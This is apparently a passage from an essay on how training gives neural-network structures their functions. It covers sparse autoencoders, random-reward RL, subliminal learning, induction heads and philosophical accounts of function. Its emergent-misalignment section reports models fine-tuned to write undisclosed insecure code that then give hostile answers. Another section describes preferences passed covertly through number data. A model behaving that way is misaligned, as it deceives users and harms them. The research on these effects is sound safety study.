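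A simple calculation suggests why this happens. Suppose the input to a layer is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where each column of $D$ stands for a word or concept and most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are zero. If the layer multiplies this by random weights $W$, the result is

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z}$$

The same few entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are active as before, but with different patterns attached. Real layers do more than multiply, but Heap and colleagues found that small random networks with the extra steps also preserved this kind of structure and perhaps sharpened it. On this account, the tool found real structure in the random networks, which came from the text and was passed on by the random weights.

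The trained networks did differ from the random ones in their later layers, where patterns tended to respond to a wider range of words. In the random networks, patterns stayed tied to one word or a few. Training had therefore produced something that the average scores did not capture. Heap and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders may well find more in trained networks than in random ones.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but randomized parts of the autoencoder. In one version, each pattern in the autoencoder's dictionary started as a random direction and had to stay fairly close to it. For one autoencoder design, this version scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the normal version. It did at least as well as the normal version on a causal test, in which researchers edit the patterns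 so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. Passing a causal test therefore doesn't establish that the autoencoder has found the network's own features.

Calling these patterns "random" is slightly misleading, because training could still change them a lot. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. A pattern that turns this far can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting direction. By comparison, two random directions in the main model's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the patterns completely, the causal score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6.

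Korznikov and colleagues showed this more clearly with artificial data, using activations built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The other patterns in those autoencoders' dictionaries helped reconstruct the activations but matched none of the features that had produced them, so they were measurement artefacts.

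### Right answers from random rewards

Stripes could spread among zebras by genetic drift, even if they gave no advantage. Something similar can happen in reinforcement learning. Models are commonly trained to do mathematics with a program that gives each final answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced this reward with others, including a coin toss. It used them to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on the 500 problems in MATH-500.

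| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| An answer in the requested format | 13.8 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |

Even a reward for wrong answers carries some information, because the model must produce a definite final answer to receive it, whereas a coin-toss reward carries none. But most of the other models, from the Llama and OLMo families, gained little from such rewards or got worse, so the result depends heavily on the starting model.

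The gain fails the response test because the coins would have fallen the same way if the changes that raised Qwen's score had lowered it instead. Training caused this useful improvement, but training did not favour anything for leading to right answers.

What did cause it is still in dispute. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often writes its reasoning as computer code, although it can't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. During training with random or wrong rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to about 90% or more. But if accuracy within each group had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have brought the total score only to

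$$0.9 \times 60.9 + 0.1 \times 28.0 = 57.6$$

This is a gain of about 8 points, and a complete switch to code would have given less than 12 points. The move to code can't explain the whole gain unless the answers with code, or those without it, also became more accurate.

In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues traced the increase in code to a detail of the training method. The method raises the probability of answers that score above the average for their question, but it stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by a set fraction. If the fraction is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 reaches the limit at 0.12, but a token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible. The limit therefore holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones and strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, so on this explanation code became more common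 because it was already common, not because it worked.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argued that Qwen's training data had included the test problems. They gave models the beginning of a problem and asked them to continue it. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", a Qwen model reproduced the rest of the question, which asks for how many values of $n$ the number $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and answered it correctly. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a newer set of problems, the rate was zero for both models.

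If random rewards only made these memories easier to retrieve, the gains should disappear on problems that Qwen can't have seen. Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and found that only correct rewards gave steady improvement. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced no reliable gain. They concluded that contamination explained the earlier gains, but this is premature. Long arithmetic expressions are a different task from the varied problems in MATH-500, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

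Part of the gain may also be a measurement artefact. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's score before training was much higher without the official question template, and that much of the apparent improvement only brought it up to that level. Shao and colleagues themselves reported, in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that adding irrelevant text to the question could raise the score by 19.4%.

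Contamination can't explain everything, however. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from random rewards on newly generated problems. The study compared two checkpoints of an OLMo model, one from the end of pre-training and one from shortly afterwards, when it had begun training on more selective, task-focused text. Both trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 and the later one gained 13.7.

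The result counts against another explanation, which Mao and colleagues attribute to Chen and colleagues. On that explanation, more accurate models gain more because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random. Both checkpoints learned from the same wrong answers, so something else about the starting model must also matter.

The wording of the input also matters. In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The model's accuracy on a separate set of real problems started at 20.5% and reached 68.5% in the best of 32 training runs. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%.

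The averages are a better guide to what random rewards do than these figures for the best runs. Individual runs change by chance, much as traits do under drift, and some happen to end up more accurate. Choosing the best run also introduces selection, because someone who trains 32 copies and keeps the most accurate one has selected that copy for accuracy, even though nothing within any single run did so. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, leaves open which explanation is correct, because the studies used different prompts, models and limits on how far probabilities could move.

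### A preference learned from numbers

Random rewards leave it unclear what training strengthened and why. The by-products of *fine-tuning*, which means further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, can be easier to trace. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, had one model, the teacher, generate data for another, the student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they largely repeated:

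1. Researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune the student on the numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

In some settings, the student names cats much more often than it did before, although its training data never mentioned an animal.

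An artificial example shows how this could happen. Suppose a student has a single weight $w$ and outputs $w$ for numbers and $3w$ for cats. Its weight starts at 1, and the teacher is the same except that its weight is 1.2. Learning to match the teacher's output for numbers raises the student's weight to 1.2, so its output for cats rises from 3 to 3.6, which also matches the teacher's.

Now suppose another student has a number output of $2w$, a cat output of $-w$ and a weight of 0.5. To match the teacher's number output of 1.2, its weight must rise to 0.6, and its cat output falls from −0.5 to −0.6. It has learned the same numbers but moved away from cats. Learning the numbers passes on the preference only if the two networks use their weights in similar ways. This fits a result from Cloud and colleagues, who did not see the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models.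 (The example is simpler than the experiment in one respect. The teacher there had different instructions, not different weights.)

Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on how the student learns. Researchers often fine-tune with *LoRA*, a method that leaves the original weights $W_0$ alone and adds a restricted change to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Training adjusts only the matrices $A$ and $B$, while $\alpha$ scales the change and the rank $r$ limits its complexity. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effects were weaker at much lower or higher ranks, and they disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights directly.

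The wording around the numbers also mattered. Before fine-tuning, one model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After rank-32 fine-tuning on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test began with the same standard introduction as the training data ("You are Qwen..."), but in only 12.9% when there was no introduction. Most of the effect came from what the added weights did at the word "Qwen".

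The title of the paper calls subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA, which is probably too strong. Cloud and colleagues found large, consistent effects when they fine-tuned models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose its method. But a student may not pick up its teacher's traits. Nief and colleagues found no effect in a Llama model.

The change inside the student still has a function. Nief and colleagues suggest that it encodes the preference as a way of reproducing the teacher's numbers. If so, training kept the change because it made the right numbers more likely, and the student's talk of wolves is a by-product. Finches' beaks likewise grew longer as a by-product of selection for deep beaks, which helped them to crack seeds. Training on the numbers would have produced the change even if it had made the student talk about teapots instead.

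### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

A by-product can also be dangerous. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without disclosing the flaws to the user. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. This wider misbehaviour did not appear when the training examples contained similar code but the user had asked for it for a computer security class, so the result depends on more than the code itself.

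This differs from removing a model's safety training. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), such a model may still refuse a direct request for help with something harmful while giving alarming answers to open questions about power or society. Later researchers got the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports instead of insecure code.

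Emergent misalignment seems much less fragile than subliminal learning. It appears in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and also when researchers fine-tune all the weights, so it isn't an artefact of LoRA. A rank-1 LoRA update, the simplest possible, is enough to produce it.

The rank-1 result suggests that the training task and the wider misbehaviour share a cause inside the network. Some results in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also suggest this. Fine-tuning changed a model's activations both on questions like those in training and on unrelated test questions, and the two sets of changes overlapped to a moderate or high degree. A model's activations before fine-tuning also helped to predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards, so the outcome depends partly on what the model was like beforehand.

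Answers about power or society never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so they could not have affected the loss. Fine-tuning caused the model to give hostile answers but did not select for them. They are therefore accidents in the technical sense, as the reliable thumping of a heart is, even though they are reliable, harmful and wholly due to training.

The hostile answers would be an accident even if they came from a general tendency to harm people that training favoured. Training may have favoured such a tendency because it made insecure code more likely, in which case the tendency itself would not be an accident. But its function, if it has one, would be to produce insecure code, because that is the effect that lowered the loss. Its effect on answers to questions about politics played no part in why training kept it.

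A remaining question is why training doesn't find a narrower change that makes the code insecure and leaves everything else alone. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules but found no strong runs that fitted the data as well and behaved better overall. Other researchers have looked for changes that avoid broad misalignment by adding a penalty to the loss based on *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the penalty covers unrelated questions, hostile answers to them raise the loss, which pushes training towards a narrower change. If a model trained this way gave bad medical advice but was otherwise polite, it would be polite partly because training had favoured politeness.

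## Experiments that change the training history

Researchers can investigate why a structure formed by changing what happens during training and checking whether the structure still forms. But most of what they know about the insides of networks comes from ablating parts of trained networks, because ablation takes far less compute than retraining.

Many of the best-studied cases concern *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that, at each word, pick out other words in the text and pass on information from them. An *induction head* is an attention head that helps the model continue a repeated phrase. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once and "Harry" appears again, the head finds what followed the first "Harry" and makes "Potter" more likely. An induction head normally depends on a *previous-token head* in an earlier layer, which gives each word information about the word before it.

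### What ablation leaves open

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) silenced every induction head in three language models as they predicted artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights then predicted no better than chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Silencing the same number of other heads made little difference. So the trained models used these heads to make their predictions, but the result doesn't show that training kept the heads for this use.

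Ablation can also mislead about what a part does now. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a small transformer with eight heads in its second layer, all of which behaved to some extent like induction heads. The network was right 99.99% of the time. Removing the strongest head lowered this to about 98%, and removing any other head had almost no effect. Yet the network still reached about 98% when the strongest head was the only one left on in that layer. Someone who removed heads one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered much.

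Ablating a head can also change what other parts of the network do. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Rushing and Nanda in which later parts of a network partly compensated for a missing head, by an amount that varied from input to input. The measured effect of an ablation therefore combines what the head did with how the rest of the network responds to its removal.

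Ablation can also make a component seem necessary when the network could recover from its loss. Suddenly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the bird recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits. Ablating part of a trained network resembles sudden silencing because the network gets no time to recover.

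The measured effect of disabling a mechanism also depends on the test. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) disabled the heads that copy individual tokens and found that models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied. A second set of heads, which copies whole words by meaning, still worked. Disabling the token-copying heads would therefore cause a large loss on a test of exact copying, but probably a much smaller one on a test of meaning.

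Even a large effect from silencing a part may not be specific to that part. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in three small models, silencing the strongest induction head hurt a copying task more than silencing any of 24 random heads. But silencing the *MLP block* in the same layer, which processes each word's information separately, had a comparable or larger effect. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that silencing a part can also hurt a network just by putting it in unfamiliar conditions.

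Better experiments can avoid some of these errors. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what operation a part performs, and predicting which later activity should change and which should stay the same. But Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that more than one explanation of the same network can pass such tests. They trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and searched its parts exhaustively. Several different circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. More than one algorithm also matched the network's responses to every intervention.

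The task was very simple, and a harder one might rule out more of the alternatives. Still, if tests of a finished network can't always determine what a part calculates, they can hardly determine which of its effects explains why it is there.

### From watching to intervening

| Method | What changes | What stays the same | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking checkpoints | Nothing | The whole training run | Which structures came first, and how long they lasted |
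| Data attribution | The importance of an example, in a calculation only | The trained weights that the calculation starts from | Which examples would strengthen a structure if they counted slightly more |
| Retraining with altered data or loss | What the network reads, or which predictions count | The design, starting weights and settings | Whether a structure's formation depends on those data or predictions |
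| Blocking or forcing activity | What a structure does during training | The data and the task | Which abilities and other structures depend on it |

The methods range from the least control over a network's history to the most, but more control doesn't always mean better evidence of function. On Wright's definition, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Blocking a structure during training tests the second clause, since it shows what the network can't learn without the structure. Testing the first clause requires changing how the structure's effect influences the loss.

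### Tracking features across checkpoints

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied two models from Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints. They applied a *crosscoder* to 32 checkpoints, from the random starting weights to step 143,000. A crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder that identifies the same features in many checkpoints at once and estimates each feature's strength in each checkpoint.

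Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present from the start, dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. Others began to form around step 1,000, and most of those lasted through more than 60% of the checkpoints. The gradual fading would be expected if training slowly removed leftover features, though the study doesn't establish its cause.

Simpler features tended to form earlier, but the correlation was moderate (0.31 in a sample of 100). Previous-token features appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the idea that induction heads depend on previous-token heads, but can't establish that they do, because one thing can form before another without causing it.

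The order in which features form can still rule out some explanations, because a feature that forms after a model has learned to do something can't be what first enabled the model to do it. Ge and colleagues also tracked which features helped a model choose the right verb in sentences like "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark phrases like "near the desk", and three of the later features each contributed most at different points in training. Ablation at the end of training would miss a feature that had mattered most halfway through.

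Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, asked whether the features that last are also the ones that matter. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder at each of seven checkpoints of two Pythia models, and matched features that responded to the same text. About 50 features in each model were stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after the first. The researchers removed these features together, measured how much the loss rose, and then did the same with two comparison groups of about the same size.

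| Features removed | Rise in loss, 160 million weights | Rise in loss, 410 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lasting features | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Features of similar rank that did not last | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Low-ranking features that fire equally often | −0.01 | 0.24 |

A feature ranks highly if many other features fire only where it does. The long-lasting features mattered most in both models, but the estimates for the smaller model are imprecise, and the ranges for its first two groups overlap. Stecher and colleagues report that the long-lasting features in the smaller model mattered about 91 times as much as the low-ranking ones, but that ratio means little because its denominator is indistinguishable from zero. In the larger model the ratio is about two.

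Most of these features formed very early, with 73% present by step 1,000 in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one. About a third were already weakly active before training began, so training seems to have strengthened some accidents of the starting weights. A simple statistical model based on features' behaviour at step 1,000 predicted which of two features would last with about 80% accuracy.

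The inputs that activated the features settled early, but the features' effect on the rest of the network kept changing. Replacing the finished features' output directions with those from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one, slightly more than removing the features altogether. Later layers had also changed since step 1,000, so the old directions may have stopped working with them. If a feature did not yet have its final effect when it formed, that effect can't explain why it formed, though it could still explain why training kept it.

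Stecher and colleagues suggest that, in the first 1% of training, selection largely determines which features will last. Their evidence is compatible with that, but tracking features can't by itself show that training kept a feature for its effect. The feature might have lasted because it fired often from the start and the rest of the network developed around it.

### Tracing a structure to its data

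Data attribution tries to identify the training examples responsible for a result. The usual tool is the *influence function*, which Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, describe as an efficient way to estimate the effect of an example without retraining. If $f$ measures something about the trained network, the influence of an example $z$ is

$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

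Here $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on that example, $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the measure, and $H$ describes how the total loss curves as the weights change. The formula estimates how quickly $f$ would change if the example counted slightly more.

In the made-up network with a single training example, the estimate is accurate when the example counts slightly more, but not when it is removed. With an L2 penalty of 0.1, the network's first weight settled at 0.909. The gradient there is −0.0909 and the curvature is 1.1, so the example's influence on the weight is 0.0909/1.1, or about 0.083. If the example counts 1% more, the weight should therefore rise by about 0.0008, and it does. If we remove the example, the same estimate puts the weight at about 0.83, but the weight would actually fall to zero because nothing else in the data supports it.

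Real networks are trained on many examples, so removing one is a smaller change, but its effect can be hard to estimate. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the results of actually removing or reweighting the data. These estimates are therefore more useful for choosing which experiments to run than for replacing them.

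Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used it to find the text that most influenced induction heads in small Pythia models. They replaced the usual measure with one for the behaviour of a single attention head. The most influential text was highly repetitive, and included computer code, database entries, and repeated strings of meaningless characters.

They then retrained the models over the period when the heads normally form, keeping the settings and random seeds the same. Leaving out up to 10% of the samples, chosen for their influence, delayed or hindered the heads' formation, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Leaving out or repeating random samples had no such effect. Adding artificial text with similar patterns raised the heads' scores by about 10–16%, which suggests that the repeated patterns mattered rather than the subject of the text.

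The influential samples affected when the heads developed but not whether they eventually did, so Chen, Luo and Pan's conclusion that the samples are necessary is too strong. Models trained without these samples eventually reached similar scores. The heads even continued to develop when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples for part of training.

That doesn't show that the heads lack a function, because other repetitive text could replace the missing samples. Similarly, no particular fly explains why zebras have stripes. To test the function, researchers have to change how copying affects the loss throughout training.

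### Changing what copying is worth

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues came close to doing this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025). They trained models with a billion weights and excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted. If "Harry Potter" appeared twice, the second "Potter" stayed in the input, but predicting it did not lower the loss. This removed about 32% of the training tokens from the loss.

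After 5,000 steps, the researchers tested how well the models could continue a random sequence they had already seen once. An ordinary model was right 93.7% of the time, and the altered model 13.3%. A control model, which ignored the same number of tokens in random places, scored 93.5%, so the loss of copying wasn't due to fewer tokens to learn from. The altered model also developed fewer and weaker induction heads.

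This is the best evidence here that copying explains induction heads. The experiment changed how copying affected the loss without changing the text, and this produced a different result inside the network. The main results come from one random seed per condition, with two supplementary runs, but the gap between conditions is very large.

However, the change penalized copying rather than just making it useless. When "Harry" appeared again, the loss counted only words that had never followed "Harry" in that text, so copying what had followed it before was always wrong. Şahin and colleagues noticed that the altered model became less likely to repeat natural text as training went on. So how many of these heads form depends on whether copying helps or harms, but we don't know how many would have formed if copying had made no difference.

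The experiment also tested a 2022 suggestion by Olsson and colleagues that induction heads underlie much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its input. Some tasks that use this ability can't be solved by copying. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", a model has to produce "Cairo". On 34 tasks like this, the altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the answer didn't appear among the examples, the altered model averaged 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. This kind of learning therefore doesn't seem to depend on a strong ability to copy.

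Chen, Luo and Pan had reported that learning from earlier text rose and fell with induction heads. But they measured this learning by how much better a model predicts late tokens in a passage than early ones, and Şahin and colleagues found that a measure of this kind mostly reflects copying. The two results are compatible because induction heads help a model copy, and the older measure made copying look like a broader ability.

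### Blocking and forcing a structure

Chen and colleagues had already changed a structure directly in 2023. They worked with BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. In such models, some attention heads focus on a word's grammatical partners, such as an adjective's noun. This pattern appeared abruptly in all three of the researchers' ordinary training runs, and the model's grammar improved soon afterwards. To find out whether the grammar depended on the pattern, they added a term to the loss:

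$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

The sum covers pairs of words with a direct grammatical link, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ penalizes such attention and so suppresses the pattern, while a negative $\lambda$ promotes it. The network's design and task stayed the same. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

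| Grammatical attention | Loss on hidden words | General language tasks | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

In the grammar test, the model has to pick the acceptable sentence from a pair, so guessing would score 0.5. Suppressing the pattern lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.67. Chen and colleagues call the pattern necessary for handling complex grammar, but also say that the model eventually comes to represent some of that grammar in other ways. The result supports the weaker claim that this kind of network learns grammar less well without the pattern. Promoting the pattern did not improve grammar, and it made the model much worse at its main task.

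Besides suppressing grammar, the penalty may also have discouraged useful attention to nearby words in general, because words with a grammatical link often stand next to each other. Penalizing attention to equally close words with no grammatical link would help to separate the two effects.

Suppressing the pattern for only 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss, though the advantage faded with longer training. Suppressing it for much longer prevented its usual abrupt appearance. Chen and colleagues think the pattern competes with another strategy, which the model learns sooner when the pattern is absent. Ablating the finished network couldn't have revealed such competition, because by then one strategy would have displaced the other.

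These experiments mainly concern Wright's second clause, because they show that good grammar depends partly on the attention pattern. They support the first clause only indirectly. The suppressed networks were worse at predicting hidden words, so the pattern probably helped prediction during ordinary training. To test the first clause directly, one would have to make grammar useless for predicting words and see whether the pattern still formed.

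Singh and colleagues controlled the structure more precisely, but in a much simpler setting. Their network received two handwritten characters with labels, then one of the characters again, and had to output its label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network couldn't memorise them. For a while it chose at random between the two labels in the sequence. Then it improved suddenly as induction heads formed.

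The researchers first retrained the network with only one head active in the second layer, once for each of the eight heads. Every version learned the task, but more slowly than the full network. So no particular head was necessary, and having several sped up learning. All the versions started from the same random weights, which may be why one head led the others in the full network.

They then *clamped* parts of the calculation, which means holding their activity at chosen values throughout training. With the first layer's work done perfectly from the start, the sudden improvement took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. By clamping different combinations, the researchers identified three processes that have to develop together:

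- carrying information forward from the previous token;
- matching the repeated character to its earlier appearance;
- copying the label to the output.

A simplified version of their illustration shows why these processes slow one another's learning. Suppose the output is the product $abc$, where each factor stands for one process, and the right answer is 1. Training then pushes $a$ up with strength $(1-abc)\,bc$. If all three factors start at 0.1, that strength is about 0.01. Clamping $b$ and $c$ at 1 raises it to 0.9, about 90 times as much. Each process is almost useless until the other two exist, so training keeps all three for their combined effect.

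Clamping also helped explain the effects of the data. Using more kinds of character delayed only the matching, while using more labels delayed only the copying. Early in training, the first layer's heads also helped the network's answers directly, but by the end this direct contribution had almost disappeared. Studying only the finished network would not have revealed this change. The direct use had become vestigial, although the heads still helped through the second layer.

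### A protocol for the French circuit

The following protocol is the author's own construction, and its thresholds are matters of judgement. It applies to the circuit that becomes active when a model is about to write French, and whose ablation makes the model's French worse. At least three explanations fit those facts:

- Training kept the circuit because it helped to predict French.
- Learning French changed other parts of the network, and the circuit appeared as a by-product.
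- The circuit formed for something else, such as accented letters in several languages, or was left over from the random starting weights.

Researchers would first need a score for the circuit, based on what it responds to and what it calculates, which stays near zero in untrained networks. They would then train a small model in five ways:

1. *Ordinary training*, to find where the circuit forms.
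2. *French uncounted*. The model reads the same text, but French tokens don't count towards the loss.
3. *Control for run 2*. The same number of tokens in other languages don't count.
4. *Circuit disconnected*. French counts as usual, but in French passages the rest of the network receives the circuit's average output instead of its actual output. The researchers still record what the circuit calculates.
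5. *Control for run 4*. The researchers disconnect the circuit for the same amount of text in other languages.

Run 2 alone can't distinguish a function from a by-product of learning French, since both would disappear if French stopped counting in training. Run 4 distinguishes them because other parts of the network still learn French, but the circuit can't help them. The score for runs 2 and 3 is the highest anywhere in the network, while the score for runs 4 and 5 is measured where the circuit formed in ordinary training.

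Each of the five kinds of run needs eight random seeds, for a total of forty runs. The five runs that share a seed start from the same weights and train on the text in the same order. If a change made no difference, a changed run would be as likely to score above its control as below it, and the chance that all eight scored below would be 1 in 256. With three seeds, that chance would be 1 in 8, which is too high to rely on the direction of the difference alone.

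The circuit counts as *lost* if all eight changed runs score below their controls and average less than 20% of the controls' score. It counts as *kept* if they average at least 80% of the controls' score and the circuit forms at about the usual time. The timing condition guards against backups. If the circuit formed much later without French, some other use may have taken over, just as the beetles' orange enzyme would have spread on the lichen.

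| French uncounted | Circuit disconnected | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | Lost | Predicting French is the circuit's function |
| Lost | Kept | The circuit is a by-product of learning French |
| Kept | Kept | Helping with French is an accident, whatever else the circuit is for |
| Kept | Lost | Undecided |

The result is also inconclusive if the circuit is only partly lost, or if the control runs fail to form it. If a disconnected circuit disappears from its usual place and a similar one forms elsewhere in the network, that strengthens the case for a function, because the new circuit formed where it could affect the predictions. If the researchers conclude that helping with French is an accident, they can repeat the test with accented letters instead.

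A circuit that formed because it helped with French may since have become vestigial. To check, the researchers can train the eight ordinary models further with the circuit disconnected in French passages, long enough for weight decay to noticeably shrink an unused circuit. If the circuit's score falls compared with a control, helping with French was still keeping it there.

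## Whether history is needed at all

The forty training runs for the French circuit would be unnecessary if the circuit's function depended only on what it does now. Philosophers who think functions depend only on the present often appeal to a story Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, usually called Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

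Davidson told the story to argue that history matters. He held that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because it has never met them, and that it has no thoughts at all. Many readers find this hard to believe, and the corresponding claim about Swampman's organs may be harder still. Its heart pumps exactly as Davidson's did, but it has no ancestors and no history of selection. On a selected-effects theory, the heart therefore has no function, and it doesn't malfunction even if it stops beating and Swampman dies.

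Millikan, in *On Swampkinds*, compares Davidson's passage with a similar one of her own from 1984, about molecules that come together by chance to form someone's double. She accepts that such a double would have no thoughts, and strictly speaking no heart or liver either, because she takes these categories to be defined by function. Her defence rests on what she calls *real kinds*, groups whose members resemble one another for a good reason. A surgeon who has studied a hundred human hearts can make inferences about the next one because common descent made them alike. Swampman's heart is like ours only by coincidence, so there would be no such grounds for inferring anything about it.

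Neander replied with the example of a "swampcow", a chance duplicate of a cow. Biologists classify animals by descent, so a swampcow isn't a cow. Some people may feel that it is one, but that is no reason for biologists to change their classification. Similarly, a feeling that Swampman's heart has a function doesn't refute an account of what biologists mean by "function".

These replies defend the theory from refutation, but they accept that something important about hearts doesn't depend on their history, whether or not we call it a function. Suppose Swampman develops chest pains. A surgeon could use a textbook on human hearts to find the blocked artery and repair it. The textbook would be right about what Swampman's heart does for his body and what would happen if it stopped.

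### Three identical networks

Chance duplicates of people never occur, but neural networks are often duplicated. Suppose that three files contain identical weights. Training on French text produced the first, the second is a copy of the first, and a random number generator produced the third by luck. The third file is almost as fanciful as Swampman. Even for a tiny network with 1,000 weights, each with 16 equally likely values, the chance of a match is 1 in $16^{1000}$, or about 1 in $10^{1204}$.

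The three networks differ only in why the French circuit is there. They give the same output for every input, and ablating the circuit does the same damage in each.

A theory that gave copies no functions would have a serious problem, because nearly every network in use is a copy. Engineers train a model once and then load its weights onto many machines. Millikan's theory handles copies well. Matthen explains in *Millikan's Historical Kinds* that, on her theory, a thing's functions depend on the earlier items it was copied from, and on why copies of some things survived when copies of others didn't. If a company distributes a model because it writes good French, the French circuit in each copy exists partly because of what the original circuit did, so it has a direct proper function. The original has a weaker claim to one, since it wasn't copied from an earlier circuit, unless successive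 versions of a network during training count as copies.

Copying the file that contains the French circuit also copies any leftover weight that does nothing, just as the green colour went along with the small balls in Sober's toy. In Sober's terms, there was selection of the leftover weight but not selection for it.

An automatic backup differs slightly, because the computer would have made it whether or not the model wrote good French. But the circuit was in the original file because it helped with French, and the backup inherits that history. On Garson's theory too, the copy can share the original's function because they are of the same type, provided the original circuit won out over competitors during training.

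The lucky file has no such history. If good French had required different weights, training would have produced those weights and the copy would have contained them, but the random number generator would still have produced the same numbers.

This lack is easy to remedy, however. If an engineer finds the lucky file and keeps it because it writes French, the file is there because of what it does, like the driftwood that someone left on the kitchen floor to hold a door open. If the engineer trains it further with weight decay, the circuit will soon be there because it still helps with French. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that Shea takes a similar view of Swampman. Shea accepts that a newly formed Swampman has no settled thoughts, but holds that its internal states can come to represent things as it learns from feedback. Landau and Keren conclude that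 a language model's lack of evolutionary history needn't prevent it from having representations. The same reasoning applies to functions, and it makes the verdict on chance duplicates easier to accept, since that verdict may hold only for a short time.

### Causal roles and goals

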